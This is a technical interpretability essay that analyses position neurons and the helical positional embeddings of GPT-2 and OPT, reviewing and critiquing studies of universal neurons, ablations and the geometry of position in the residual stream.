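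The contexts contained only 512 tokens, so the comparison also leaves out the second half of GPT-2's positional embedding table. A neuron that switches on at the 600th position would have looked permanently off, and one that switches every 512 positions would have looked constant because only half its cycle was covered. Gurnee and colleagues treat the 105 neurons they found that respond to the BOS token as a separate group.

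In OPT, the number of position neurons per layer peaks twice, once within the first third of the layers and again later. Gurnee and colleagues report no second peak in GPT-2. The models may differ, or the search in GPT-2 may have missed a second peak. OPT's later position neurons have weaker patterns, meaning the text affects them more, and such neurons are less likely to correlate well across independently trained copies.

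### Can correlation recognize a shared position code?

Correlation between single neurons works well for a neuron that detects the word "weather", because the word occurs at the same tokens whichever model processes the text. Position neurons are harder to match this way. The ten strong oscillatory neurons in the second layer of OPT-125M together cover the text with shifted versions of nearly the same pattern, and two models could cover it equally well with different shifts. The calculations below estimate how such neurons would score on the correlation test. They rest on simple assumptions, and Gurnee and colleagues did not report them.

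Suppose a neuron in one copy has the activation $\cos(\omega t + \phi)$ at position $t$, and a neuron in another copy has $\cos(\omega t + \psi)$. The two waves have the same period but different phases. Over a whole number of cycles, their correlation is

$$\rho = \cos(\phi - \psi)$$

The correlation falls below 0.5 when the phase gap exceeds 60 degrees. If the second copy had only one such neuron, with a random phase, the gap would be under 60 degrees one time in three. With ten neurons whose phases are evenly spaced, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so one of the ten is always within 18 degrees of the first copy's neuron and has a correlation of at least 0.95 with it.

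A group of neurons like the one in OPT would probably pass the test easily, since each of the ten neurons in one copy of the model would closely match a neuron in the other, even if no two had the same phase. A high excess correlation can therefore come from dense coverage of the same cycle, even if training doesn't tend to produce any particular neuron.

A mismatch lowers the correlation more for real activations than for full sine waves. GELU removes most of the negative half of a wave, and a neuron with a very strong input may be close to an on-off switch. The table gives the correlation for each shape. In the last two columns, the neuron is on half the time.

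| Phase gap | Full sine wave | Sine wave without its negative half | On-off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Period matters more than phase, because two sine waves that complete four and five cycles over the same stretch of text have zero correlation however they are shifted. If each copy of GPT-2 learned a different period, the test would find no match, even if the copies' position codes had the same form and precision.

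The baseline makes the test stricter still, especially for a signal that many neurons share. A random mixture of a layer's neurons contains a little of every signal in the layer. Let $p$ be the share of the layer's total variance that the signal of neuron $i$ can account for. If the rest of the variance is spread over many neurons, the best correlation between neuron $i$ and the layer's mixtures is roughly

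$$\bar\rho_{\max} \approx \frac{z\sqrt{p}}{\sqrt{1-p+z^2p}}$$

where $z$ is the largest value one expects among as many standard normal draws as there are mixtures, about 3.5 for the 3,072 mixtures in a layer of GPT-2 small. If the signal accounts for 1% of the variance, the baseline is already about 0.33, and a neuron needs a raw correlation of 0.83 to count as universal. Five evenly spaced sine waves would no longer guarantee a match, and six would. If the signal accounts for a little under 3% of the variance, the baseline reaches 0.5, and even a perfect partner cannot lift the excess above the cut. The neurons in the published plots passed, so their baselines must have been lower than that. But the calculation shows how a position signal could fail the test because too many neurons carry it.

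Text also lowers the correlation. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of a neuron's variance that its position accounts for, and $r$ the correlation between the average curves of two neurons. If whatever else drives the two neurons is unrelated, their correlation is

$$\rho = \eta_a\,\eta_b\, r$$

If position explains 60% of the variance in each neuron, two neurons with identical position curves have a correlation of only 0.6. Subtracting even a modest baseline makes the pair fail the test, so the test would tend to miss weaker position neurons like those in the later layers of OPT.

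The test can make two copies of the model appear to share a single-threshold neuron even when the thresholds are noticeably different. In a 512-token text, a neuron that is on for the first 128 positions and one that is on for the first 256 have a correlation of 0.58. With thresholds at 200 and 256, the correlation is 0.80.

Comparing groups of neurons would avoid the problem with phases. Any wave of a given period is a weighted sum of two others with the same period, as long as those two are not exactly in or out of phase:

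$$\cos(\omega t + \phi) = \cos\phi\,\cos\omega t - \sin\phi\,\sin\omega t$$

One could therefore use linear regression to predict the average curve of each position neuron in one copy from all the position neurons in another. If this works even for neurons that no single neuron in the other copy matches well, the copies share the position code but split it differently among their neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite similar results from earlier work, mostly on vision models, in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces with different basis vectors. The phases may still agree across copies, because every text starts at the first position, which gives all copies a common reference point.

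### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training in the five copies of GPT-2 small. They examined the copies after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens of the Pile. The table gives the percentage of neurons that were universal at each point for three cutoffs.

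| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The 5.71% figure may be higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found because the two studies counted universal neurons differently, rather than because universal neurons disappear near the end of training. Nandan and colleagues compared one copy with each of the others separately and averaged the percentages. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 counts as universal in two of their four comparisons. Gurnee and colleagues would not count it, because its average excess correlation is 0.475.

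Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early and increase steadily. At a cutoff of 0.5, however, most of the increase comes before 200,000 steps, and the percentage of universal neurons has already reached 83% of its final value at the first checkpoint. The study therefore did not observe how the neurons emerge, since this happened before its first measurement.

Neurons that become universal during training usually stay universal. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Persistence was lowest in layers 2 to 5. Position neurons are concentrated in layers 0 to 2, which overlap the least stable range only at layer 2, and the averages by layer do not show how persistent the position neurons themselves were.

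In the 125M OPT-style model that Voita and colleagues trained, oscillatory neurons appeared only after 150,000 steps. The five copies of GPT-2 small are similar to that model in size and training text, and they have checkpoints from before and after that step. The mutual-information test would be worth running on each checkpoint to see whether oscillatory neurons appear late in all five copies or whether the OPT-style run was unusual.

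### Does the model need its non-universal neurons?

Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured the increase in loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's predicted probabilities move further from the original ones. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little at every checkpoint and in every copy. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

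The result for the non-universal neurons is hard to believe as it stands. At 300,000 steps they make up about 94% of the MLP neurons, or roughly 34,800. Each has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias, so the result implies that about 53 million of the model's 124 million parameters could be removed without retraining and with almost no harm to the model. Nandan and colleagues report the same trends with the cutoff at 0.6, where only about 890 neurons are universal, an average of 74 per layer. Those neurons would have to account for nearly all of the MLP layers' contribution to the model's performance.

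Gurnee and colleagues' observations about non-universal neurons make the result more surprising. These neurons tend to fire more often than universal ones, so setting them to zero should disturb more tokens. The neurons that fire most often lie mainly in the first quarter of the network. Their input and output weights point in almost opposite directions, so when one is on, it reduces the component of the residual stream that it reads. Deleting thousands of these neurons should leave later layers with vectors quite unlike those they received in training.

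One possible explanation is how the comparison was made. Nandan and colleagues describe the non-universal neurons as a control. If the control had been a random sample as large as the universal group, a small effect would be unremarkable, and the experiment would show only that universal neurons matter more than average. But they state that they removed all the non-universal neurons, and the claim must be judged on that description. Repeating the experiment on a model this small would take little compute. A rerun should report the loss of the reduced model next to that of a model with no MLP neurons, and include random groups of equal size.

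In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues take the small number of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of what a network does. That conclusion fits poorly with this experiment, because if the other 94% of neurons contributed almost nothing, single neurons would be a fairly good unit. They left the remark out of the published version.

Using zero as the replacement value matters too. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers remove components in very different ways and have not agreed on the best one. Zero is a poor choice for a position neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for the first three quarters of every text and 0 afterwards. Setting it to zero removes the information about position, but it also removes an average contribution of 1.5 that later layers may rely on. Replacing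 the activation with 1.5 everywhere would remove only the information. Shuffling the neuron's activations among positions would do the same while keeping their usual range.

Nandan and colleagues do not separate position neurons from the rest. Position neurons are concentrated in the first three layers and unigram neurons, the most common family, in the first two, so losing unigram neurons could easily account for the large effect in the first layer. The paper proposes removing one family at a time as future work, and until someone does, its experiment provides no evidence about whether GPT-2 needs its position neurons.

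### Comparing different model families

Matching neurons between model families is harder than between seeds. Models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so a neuron's activations in one model have no exact counterparts in the other. Researchers have partly moved on to comparing features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues (2025) that found significant alignment between such features across models. Position remains difficult to compare, because an autoencoder that represents a circular signal with a limited number of directions has to place them somewhere on the circle, and two autoencoders may place them differently.

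A position neuron's curve of average activation against position does not depend on which words the tokens stand for, so one can compare curves from two models directly, even if the models use different tokenizers and were trained on different texts. The comparison would have to allow for context length, since OPT's window is twice as long as GPT-2's. A threshold at the 512th position in both models would suggest that absolute position matters, while thresholds a quarter of the way through each model's window would suggest that training fits the neurons to the window's length.

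## What shape does position take in the residual stream?

Position neurons get their signal from the residual stream, where GPT-2 adds it through the positional embedding table. Researchers usually examine such a table with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, a plot along them leaves out very little.

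### The helix in GPT-2's table

In GPT-2 small, three directions hold about 90% of the variance, and the positions lie along them in order on a helix. Roughly, the vector for position $t$ is

$$p_t \approx m + R\cos(\omega t)\,u_1 + R\sin(\omega t)\,u_2 + a t\,u_3$$

where $m$ is a fixed vector and $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular unit directions. The sine and cosine terms go round a circle of radius $R$, completing a turn every $2\pi/\omega$ positions. The last term moves steadily along the axis of the helix, so that positions a full turn apart still have different vectors.

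The circle contributes $R^2\cos(\omega(t-s))$ to the dot product between the vectors for positions $t$ and $s$. Two position vectors should therefore become less similar as their positions get farther apart, then more similar again as the separation approaches a full turn. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) found this periodic pattern in GPT-2 models of every size.

Of nine GPT-2 models (four from OpenAI and five of the Stanford copies), all but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL, have a clear helix. The Stanford helices are noisier and make more turns than OpenAI's, and three directions capture less of their variance. Oscillatory neurons that read the circle would therefore have different periods in models with different numbers of turns, and the correlation test would miss them.

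In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so positions in the table are spread further apart and stray from the helix, and leaving them out substantially raises the share of variance in three directions. The first and last positions are outliers. Farrell, in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, found a helix with the same two outliers in a small transformer that has no MLP layers, so the helix does not depend on MLP neurons. In that model, the last position lies close to the origin of the plot. No later token can attend to it, so its vector can affect only the prediction made at that position. If the training code supplies no next token there, the vector gets no gradient.

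Three directions give the overall shape, but the remaining 10% of the variance also carries information. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) used linear regression to predict each position from its vector, testing on held-out positions. Over the first 512 positions of GPT-2's table, the average error was 1.03 positions. A linear function of a circle is a sine wave, which repeats on every turn, so the regression must have relied on the axis and the smaller components. The error was 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT, two models that read text in both directions. Wang and Chen conclude that such models do not learn absolute position. This is too strong for BERT, since guessing the middle position every time would give an error of 128. Some of BERT's information about position may also lie on a curve that linear regression can't convert back to position.

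A sparse autoencoder can represent the same curve as a set of overlapping segments. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined one trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer, using texts of 128 tokens. Only about 50 of its 24,576 features depended on position, and each was active over a short range of positions. Each of these features is easy to label, for example as "around the 40th position", but the labels don't show how the segments join, so someone who saw only the 50 features could easily miss that they lie on one smooth curve.

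### Lengths and angles

After the first 100 positions, the vectors in the table have nearly constant length. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the lengths for the small, medium and large models and argued that this limits a side effect of LayerNorm. Once the constants are folded into the next layer's weights, LayerNorm amounts to dividing the sum of token and position vectors by its length. The token's contribution to the first attention layer is therefore

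$$\frac{e}{|e + p_t|} \approx \frac{e}{\sqrt{|e|^2 + |p_t|^2}}$$

where the approximation assumes that $e$ and $p_t$ are perpendicular. Take a token vector of length 4 and a position vector of length 3. Their sum has length 5, and the token's share after normalization is 4/5, or 0.8. If the position vector had length 6 somewhere else in the text, the same token would shrink to 0.55 there. With position vectors of constant length, a word has the same strength wherever it stands.

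The perpendicularity assumption holds fairly well. Gibson reports that the largest cosine between any token vector and any position vector is 0.15, and that it comes from a "glitch token", one of a few vocabulary entries that models handle erratically. In the example above, a cosine of 0.15 would lower the token's share from 0.8 to 0.75.

Small cosines are weak evidence that training separated tokens from positions, though. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in magnitude. If the 50,257 token vectors pointed in random directions, the largest cosine between any of them and a given position vector would be about 0.15.

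Comparing the two tables as wholes gives stronger evidence that the position vectors mostly occupy directions the token vectors barely use. A singular value decomposition ranks a table's directions by how much of its total squared length they hold. About 30 directions capture the position table very well, while the token table is spread over many more. Each of the 768 token directions can be scored from 0 to 1 by how much of it lies within the 30 position directions. These scores add up to 30, so each would be about 0.04 if the two tables were unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the overlap is concentrated in the token table's weakest directions. A small overlap with the strongest token directions remains unexplained.

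The main position directions are also concentrated in about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so training comes close to reserving coordinates for position. Perpendicular subspaces could also be spread over all the coordinates, so perpendicularity doesn't explain this concentration, and its cause is unknown.

### Positional means in later layers

Beyond the input, there is no table to inspect. Attention and MLP layers add vectors that depend on both token and position, and the position part has to be estimated from many texts. Song and Zhong (2023) did this by splitting the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

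$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left after subtracting all three. Statisticians use the same split in a two-way analysis of variance.

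Here is an invented example with two texts, three positions and a single coordinate:

| | First position | Second position | Third position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Text B | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Subtracting the global mean of 6 gives positional means of −3, 1 and 2, and context means of −1 for text A and 1 for text B. The 9 at the second position of text B is then 6 + 1 + 1 + 1, the sum of the global mean, the positional mean, the context mean and a remainder. The remainder at the second position of text A is −1. Song and Zhong split every coordinate this way, so each part is a vector with as many coordinates as the residual stream.

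At GPT-2's input, the method mostly returns the positional table with its average subtracted, because averaging over many texts leaves roughly the same mix of tokens at each position. In later layers, where the results are more informative, the positional means still form a smooth curve, often a spiral, in few dimensions. Song and Zhong estimate their rank in GPT-2, the number of directions needed to describe them, at roughly a dozen. Nearly all their variation is at low frequencies, so neighbouring positions have similar means. Similar curves appear across layers and in BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, even though BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector to the residual stream. The positional means are nearly perpendicular to the context means, which cluster by topic.

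Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's positional means grow more than tenfold in length with depth, so most of the curve in later layers must come from what the layers add rather than from the original table, which the residual stream carries forward. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) reports that the layers of a different transformer also change the position signal. That model's fixed sinusoidal position vectors used all 128 dimensions, but after the encoder the signal had shrunk to three main dimensions and formed a helix.

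As in the search for position neurons, the pattern could come from the texts. Song and Zhong checked this by giving BLOOM sequences of random tokens, and the smooth, low-dimensional structure remained. Random sequences have no typical openings or endings, so BLOOM itself must produce the curve. For GPT-2, they used program code from GitHub, which is a weaker control because code has typical openings of its own. But GPT-2 receives a position vector at every token, so it would be surprising if the texts were responsible.

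*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) has since reported the helix in GPT-2's middle layers, using a similar method. Ning and colleagues averaged the internal vectors at each position over 128 passages from old books, each 1,024 tokens long, and plotted the averages along every pair of the six main directions. It is unclear which model the plots show, because the paper names GPT-2 Large but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, which fits GPT-2 small. In the middle layers, they also found that the vector at the first position is far longer than the others. An outlier of that size would dominate a PCA and hide the curve. Song and Zhong left out the first position, along with the final layer.

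### Other models with learned tables

Not every learned position table has GPT-2's periodic pattern. Luo and Love compared the cosine similarities between position vectors in several model families.

| Models | Pattern in the position table |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Strongly periodic |
| OPT 350M | Periodic, like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No clear periodic structure |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Periodic |
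| Galactica 6.7B | Closer to a steady decline with distance |
| CodeParrot 110M | Periodic, but different from GPT-2 |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Different from both CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 of the same size |

The Galactica models were trained on academic papers, and CodeParrot is a GPT-2 architecture trained on Python code. Luo and Love suggest that training data shapes the pattern. Model size also seems to matter, but its effect differs between model families, since even OPT's smallest model lacks the periodic pattern. The unusual placement of LayerNorm in OPT 350M does not seem to explain why that model stands out, because GPT-2 is periodic even though it places LayerNorm as the other OPT models do.

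The OPT results don't fit easily with the idea that oscillatory neurons simply read a helix in the table. The 125M, 1.3B and 2.7B models all have such neurons, but none has a clearly periodic table. The tables could still contain a smaller circle that cosine similarity doesn't reveal, because a table's largest components dominate that measure. Alternatively, the first layer could produce the periodic signal itself.

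In an encoder, the shape of position also seems to depend on whether position has its own coordinates. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes a version of the encoder NeoBERT that keeps position in a separate 48-dimensional vector. Two directions hold 94.1% of the variance in its learned position table, and both vary slowly with position. The baseline also has learned position vectors but does not keep them separate. Two directions hold only 23.4% of the variance in its table, and the main components vary quickly. The paper presents the first result as support for Song and Zhong's findings. The baseline is evidence against them, because it shows that a learned table can be useful to a model without being smooth or low-dimensional.

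### Explanations for the curve

Part of the pattern needs very little explanation. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed the position table of a small language model through training. Its PCA plots gradually turned into Lissajous curves, the looping figures one gets by plotting one sine wave against another. As that paper points out, a random walk in many dimensions produces them too. For a long random walk, the $k$-th principal component is a cosine that completes $k/2$ cycles, and its share of the variance is

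$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first three principal components of a random walk hold about 83% of its variance. GPT-2's 90% is not much higher, so the small number of dimensions mostly reflects the similarity between the vectors of neighbouring positions. The helix is harder to explain this way, because a circle needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter-cycle apart, and the components of a random walk all have different frequencies.

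One proposed explanation is that a helix lets a head compare positions in the same way everywhere in a text. Suppose instead that the position vectors lay on a straight line. LayerNorm aside, the positional part of the attention score from any given token would then be a linear function of the key's position. Its highest value would always be at one end of the allowed range, either the first token or the current one, and no head could use position to single out the token five places back. On a circle, a head can rotate each query by the angle that corresponds to five positions. The score from position $t$ to position $s$ then varies as

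$$\cos\big(\omega(t - 5 - s)\big)$$

which peaks at $s = t - 5$ for every $t$. The sinusoidal table that Vaswani and colleagues used consists of many such circles, which is why, as the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes, the dot product of two of its vectors depends only on the distance between them.

A large, slow circle does this imprecisely, however. If a turn took 500 positions, the wave would need an amplitude of about 29,000 for the softmax to give the token five places back ten times the weight of its neighbour. With a turn of 10 positions, an amplitude of 12 would be enough. Heads that need exact offsets must therefore rely on faster waves, which in GPT-2 would have to come from outside the three main directions. The helix could support broader comparisons, such as attending to roughly the last hundred tokens.

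The comparison is also only approximately the same at every position, as experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest, since shifting positions harmed performance. The curve is not uniform either, because the vectors at the start of OpenAI's tables are longer and more widely spaced.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for words in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. The researchers show that a word-embedding model trained on such statistics places the months on a circle, with higher-frequency waves in other directions. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof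 to other symmetries, such as those relating musical chords.

Applying this result to position tables requires an analogy, because positions are not words and have no co-occurrence counts. The analogy assumes that training favours position vectors whose similarity depends only on distance. Under that assumption, it would explain the sine waves but not the helix. The positions in a text have a beginning and an end, like years and unlike months. For such a sequence, if similarity falls off exponentially with distance, the theory of Karkada and colleagues gives components of different frequencies, as in a random walk. A helix with several turns requires one frequency to dominate, and symmetry alone does not determine which frequency that should be or explain why the Stanford models make more turns than OpenAI's.

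LayerNorm is another reason for the curve to bend. Dividing by length would collapse a straight line through the origin to two points, and would turn any other straight line into an arc of at most half a circle. The line has to curl to keep 1,024 positions distinct without the vectors growing long, but many curled shapes besides a helix would do this.

None of these experiments isolates the cause. Gibson proposed the LayerNorm argument without training a model to test it, and Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on words. The best available evidence comes from Luo and Love, who examined three models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The models were trained on neuroscience articles with the tokens in forward, backward or permuted order. In all three, the similarity between position vectors fell weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and then returned to it.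 Some of the structure can therefore arise without natural word order, but GPT-2's architecture, including LayerNorm, is not enough to produce GPT-2's strong periodicity. Researchers could learn more with fairly little compute by training otherwise identical small models with and without LayerNorm, and on several kinds of text.

### What an average by position leaves out

Positional means show that position affects a layer's vectors, but not that later layers use the differences. They also miss effects of position that depend on the text. If a coordinate rose with position in stories and fell by the same amount in program code, its positional means would be flat in a sample balanced between the two, and the whole effect would be in the remainder.

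The small model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* learned to use its positional embeddings during training. Setting them to zero made little difference to the loss at first, and began to raise it only at a particular stage.

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) removed positional means from the attention layers of one of their models, a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama that they had trained further without any position encoding. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, rose from 7.56 to over 1,000 when they removed the means for the first four positions, but only to 8.20 when they removed everything except those means. For positions 4 to 256, the corresponding perplexities were 13.36 and 10.55, a much smaller difference. The very large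 effect at the first few tokens may reflect the loss of the attention sink more than the loss of information about order, because many heads depend on having a particular vector at the start.

Swapping the positional means of two positions at a chosen layer would be a more specific test, because it would change which position the vectors indicate without removing anything. Ran-Milo and colleagues did a similar swap in GPT-2, but only between the first two positions. They swapped the embedding plus the first MLP layer's response, which they call the effective positional encoding (EPE). The same experiment on two positions in the middle of a text, half a turn apart on the helix, would show whether GPT-2's predictions depend on the curve there.

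## Why compute position in neurons when the table already supplies it?

GPT-2 adds a position vector from a table to every token before the first layer, so a neuron whose output depends almost entirely on position seems redundant. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons "potentially unexpected" for this reason. They point out that the model could have learned the same outputs directly in the table, with less variation from text to text.

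Let $\bar a(t)$ be a neuron's average activation at position $t$. On average, the neuron adds $\bar a(t)\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the residual stream, and training could have put the same vector into the table:

$$p_t' = p_t + \bar a(t)\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The table has a separate row for every position, so this works for any curve, including one that switches on and off.

Unigram neurons raise the same question, because the token embedding table could supply their outputs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the token embeddings, which may lack the capacity to hold all the information the model needs about a token. That is plausible for tokens, because GPT-2 has to fit 50,257 token vectors into the residual stream and reuses them at the output to score possible next tokens, which restricts what they can encode. The position table has only 1,024 rows and isn't reused at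 the output, and about 90% of its variance lies in three directions. It has room for much more information, so position neurons need a different explanation.

### From a helix to an oscillatory neuron

It helps to work out first what a neuron can do with the helix in GPT-2's table. Take a neuron in the first MLP layer whose input weights have length $c$ and lie in the plane of the circle, at an angle $\phi$ to $u_1$. Leaving aside the token, attention and LayerNorm, its input at position $t$ is

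$$w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot p_t + b_{\mathrm{in}} = A\cos(\omega t - \phi) + b, \qquad A = cR$$

where $b$ combines the neuron's bias with the contribution of the fixed vector $m$. The neuron is on whenever the input is positive. If a full turn takes $P$ positions and $b$ lies between $-A$ and $A$, the number of positions per turn at which it is on is

$$\frac{P}{\pi}\arccos\left(-\frac{b}{A}\right)$$

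Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi t/512) - 0.5$, which completes a turn every 512 positions, counting from 0. The input is positive when the cosine exceeds 0.5, which happens within 60 degrees, or about 85 positions, of each peak. Over GPT-2's whole window, the neuron is on at positions 0 to 85, 427 to 597 and 939 to 1,023. This makes it an oscillatory neuron, and its mutual information with position is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69.

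Changing $\phi$ shifts the pattern along the text, and raising $b$ lengthens the stretches where the neuron is on. If the input weights instead point along the axis of the helix, the input rises or falls steadily and crosses zero at most once, which gives a both-extremes neuron. One curve in the table can therefore produce both types of neuron that indicate position most sharply.

Larger weights make the switching sharper. With $A = 1$, the example neuron's GELU output peaks at only 0.35 and dips to −0.17 between peaks, so the neuron doesn't switch cleanly between "on" and "off". If $A$ and $b$ are ten times larger, the peak is 5, and the output is within 0.05 of zero once the position is about 18 places beyond the edge of an on-stretch.

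LayerNorm divides the wave by the length of the whole vector, so the edges depend on the text. Suppose the position vector has length 3 and is perpendicular to the token vector, and $A = 1$ when the token vector has length 4. The neuron then switches off 85 positions after its peak for that token, compared with 92 for a token vector of length 3 and 77 for one of length 5. This variation comes from the tokens, so it occurs even though the position vectors have nearly constant length, as Gibson measured. The table's own output would not vary with the tokens.

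The period of 512 is a round number for illustration. Yedidia plots the helices in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* but does not give their periods, which are shorter in the Stanford copies that Gurnee and colleagues studied than in OpenAI's models. Anyone with the weights could check the derivation without choosing a period, by computing $w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot p_t + b_{\mathrm{in}}$ for a neuron in the first MLP layer at all 1,024 positions and comparing the result with the neuron's measured average curve. If the neuron gets its position information from the table, the two curves should rise and fall together.

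The check would be even more useful for OPT-125M, which has oscillatory neurons although Luo and Love found no clear periodic structure in its position table.

### What a threshold adds

The most obvious difference is that a neuron has an activation function and the table doesn't. An attention head computes its keys linearly from the normalized stream. If the helix were its only source of position, a key could change with position only as a slow wave plus a steady slope. It could not stay constant for 85 positions and then drop, as the signal from a neuron with a sharp threshold does.

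Thresholds also create faster waves. With a ReLU, the output of the neuron in the example is a sum of cosines:

$$0.11 + 0.20\cos\theta + 0.14\cos 2\theta + 0.07\cos 3\theta + \dots, \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi t}{512}$$

The second wave has a period of 256 positions and is 70% as strong as the original, and the third has a period of about 171. A handful of such neurons would give later heads a finer position signal than the helix alone, but would not produce the very fast waves that heads need to pick out exact distances.

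This explains why an on-off signal might be useful, but not why a neuron should produce it. The table is a list of learned vectors, so it could hold on-off patterns or fast waves just as well as a smooth curve. Any explanation based on the threshold must therefore also include a reason why the signal is easier to learn in a neuron than in the table.

Weight decay may be part of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues mention it as a reason for spreading one computation over several duplicate neurons, but it could also favour neurons over the table. Suppose the model uses a signal of height 1 at half of the positions. Putting it in a new direction of the table adds 512 to the table's sum of squared weights, or 256 if the signal runs from −½ to ½. A neuron can reuse the wave already in the table. If that wave has an amplitude of 2 after LayerNorm, input and output weights with squared lengths of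 0.5 each are enough for a peak output of 1, so the neuron's squared weights add up to 1. Its signal would be rounded instead of square, but its penalty would be hundreds of times smaller.

The saving comes from using one set of neuron weights for every position, whereas the table stores each position separately. The argument holds only if training applies weight decay to the position table, and only for signals that a neuron can make from a curve already in the residual stream. Training two small models that differ only in whether the table has weight decay would test it.

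### Keeping the signal out of the first layers

Everything in the table reaches every layer, whereas a neuron in the first MLP layer affects only later layers. If training moved that neuron's output into the table, the first attention layer and the first MLP layer would receive it too.

GPT-2 might work worse if the position vectors in its table had larger norms, because the token would then make up a smaller share of the input after LayerNorm. The weaker token signal would probably do the most harm in the first two layers, which contain most of the unigram neurons.

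GPT-2 small's weights fit this account. The LayerNorm gains in the first layer scale down the coordinates in which the position vectors are most active. The first MLP layer as a whole responds strongly to the main directions of the token table and hardly at all to those of the position table. This suggests that most of the layer works better with little positional input, though it doesn't rule out position neurons there, because a few among 3,072 would barely affect the layer's overall response. In the first attention layer, by contrast, the queries and keys are well aligned with the strongest position directions.

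Neurons could also renew the position signal for later layers, where the original position vector has less effect because the residual stream has grown in norm. But this would better explain position neurons deep in the network, like those in OPT, than GPT-2's, which are mostly in the first three layers.

All this evidence is indirect. It shows that delaying a signal could be useful, not that position neurons exist because of it.

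### Combining position with content

A neuron can also respond to a token only in certain positions, which no linear function of GPT-2's input can do. Suppose a neuron detects the word "import" in the first 100 positions. Its token term is 1 for "import" and 0 for other words, its position term is 1 in the first 100 positions and 0 elsewhere, and its bias is −1.5. The neuron's input is the sum of these terms, which is 0.5 when both conditions hold and at most −0.5 otherwise.

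Leaving LayerNorm aside, the threshold is necessary because a sum of a token term and a position term cannot single out an early "import". In any such sum, the values for an early "import" and a late "the" must add up to the same total as the values for a late "import" and an early "the". The detector would need the first total to be 1 and the second to be 0.

This explanation works well for the many position neurons in OPT that depend on both position and text, but not for the strong ones, whose activation hardly changes with the text. Those might still provide a clean signal, such as "within the first 100 positions", that neurons in later layers combine with content. This would fit the hypothesis of Voita and colleagues that early layers use position to help recognize short sequences of tokens. Supporting this idea would require finding later neurons whose input weights align with the position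 neurons' output weights, and nobody seems to have reported any.

### Are they left over from training?

To explain why one model has several neurons for the same feature, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some of the duplicates may have been useful earlier in training and are now stuck. They did not apply this idea to position neurons, but it could apply to them too.

Oscillatory neurons appeared only late in the training of Voita and colleagues' 125M model, which is evidence against the idea that they are remnants of an early stage of training. Simpler position neurons were present from the first checkpoint and could be such remnants.

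Weight decay is also a problem for the idea, because training does nothing to offset the decay of a neuron that no longer helps. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99994, and 100,000 steps at that rate would shrink them to about 0.25% of their original size. The learning rate falls during training, so the actual decline would be slower, but a neuron with no use should still fade. Universal neurons typically have unusually large weights, although Gurnee and colleagues do not report the weights of the position neurons separately.

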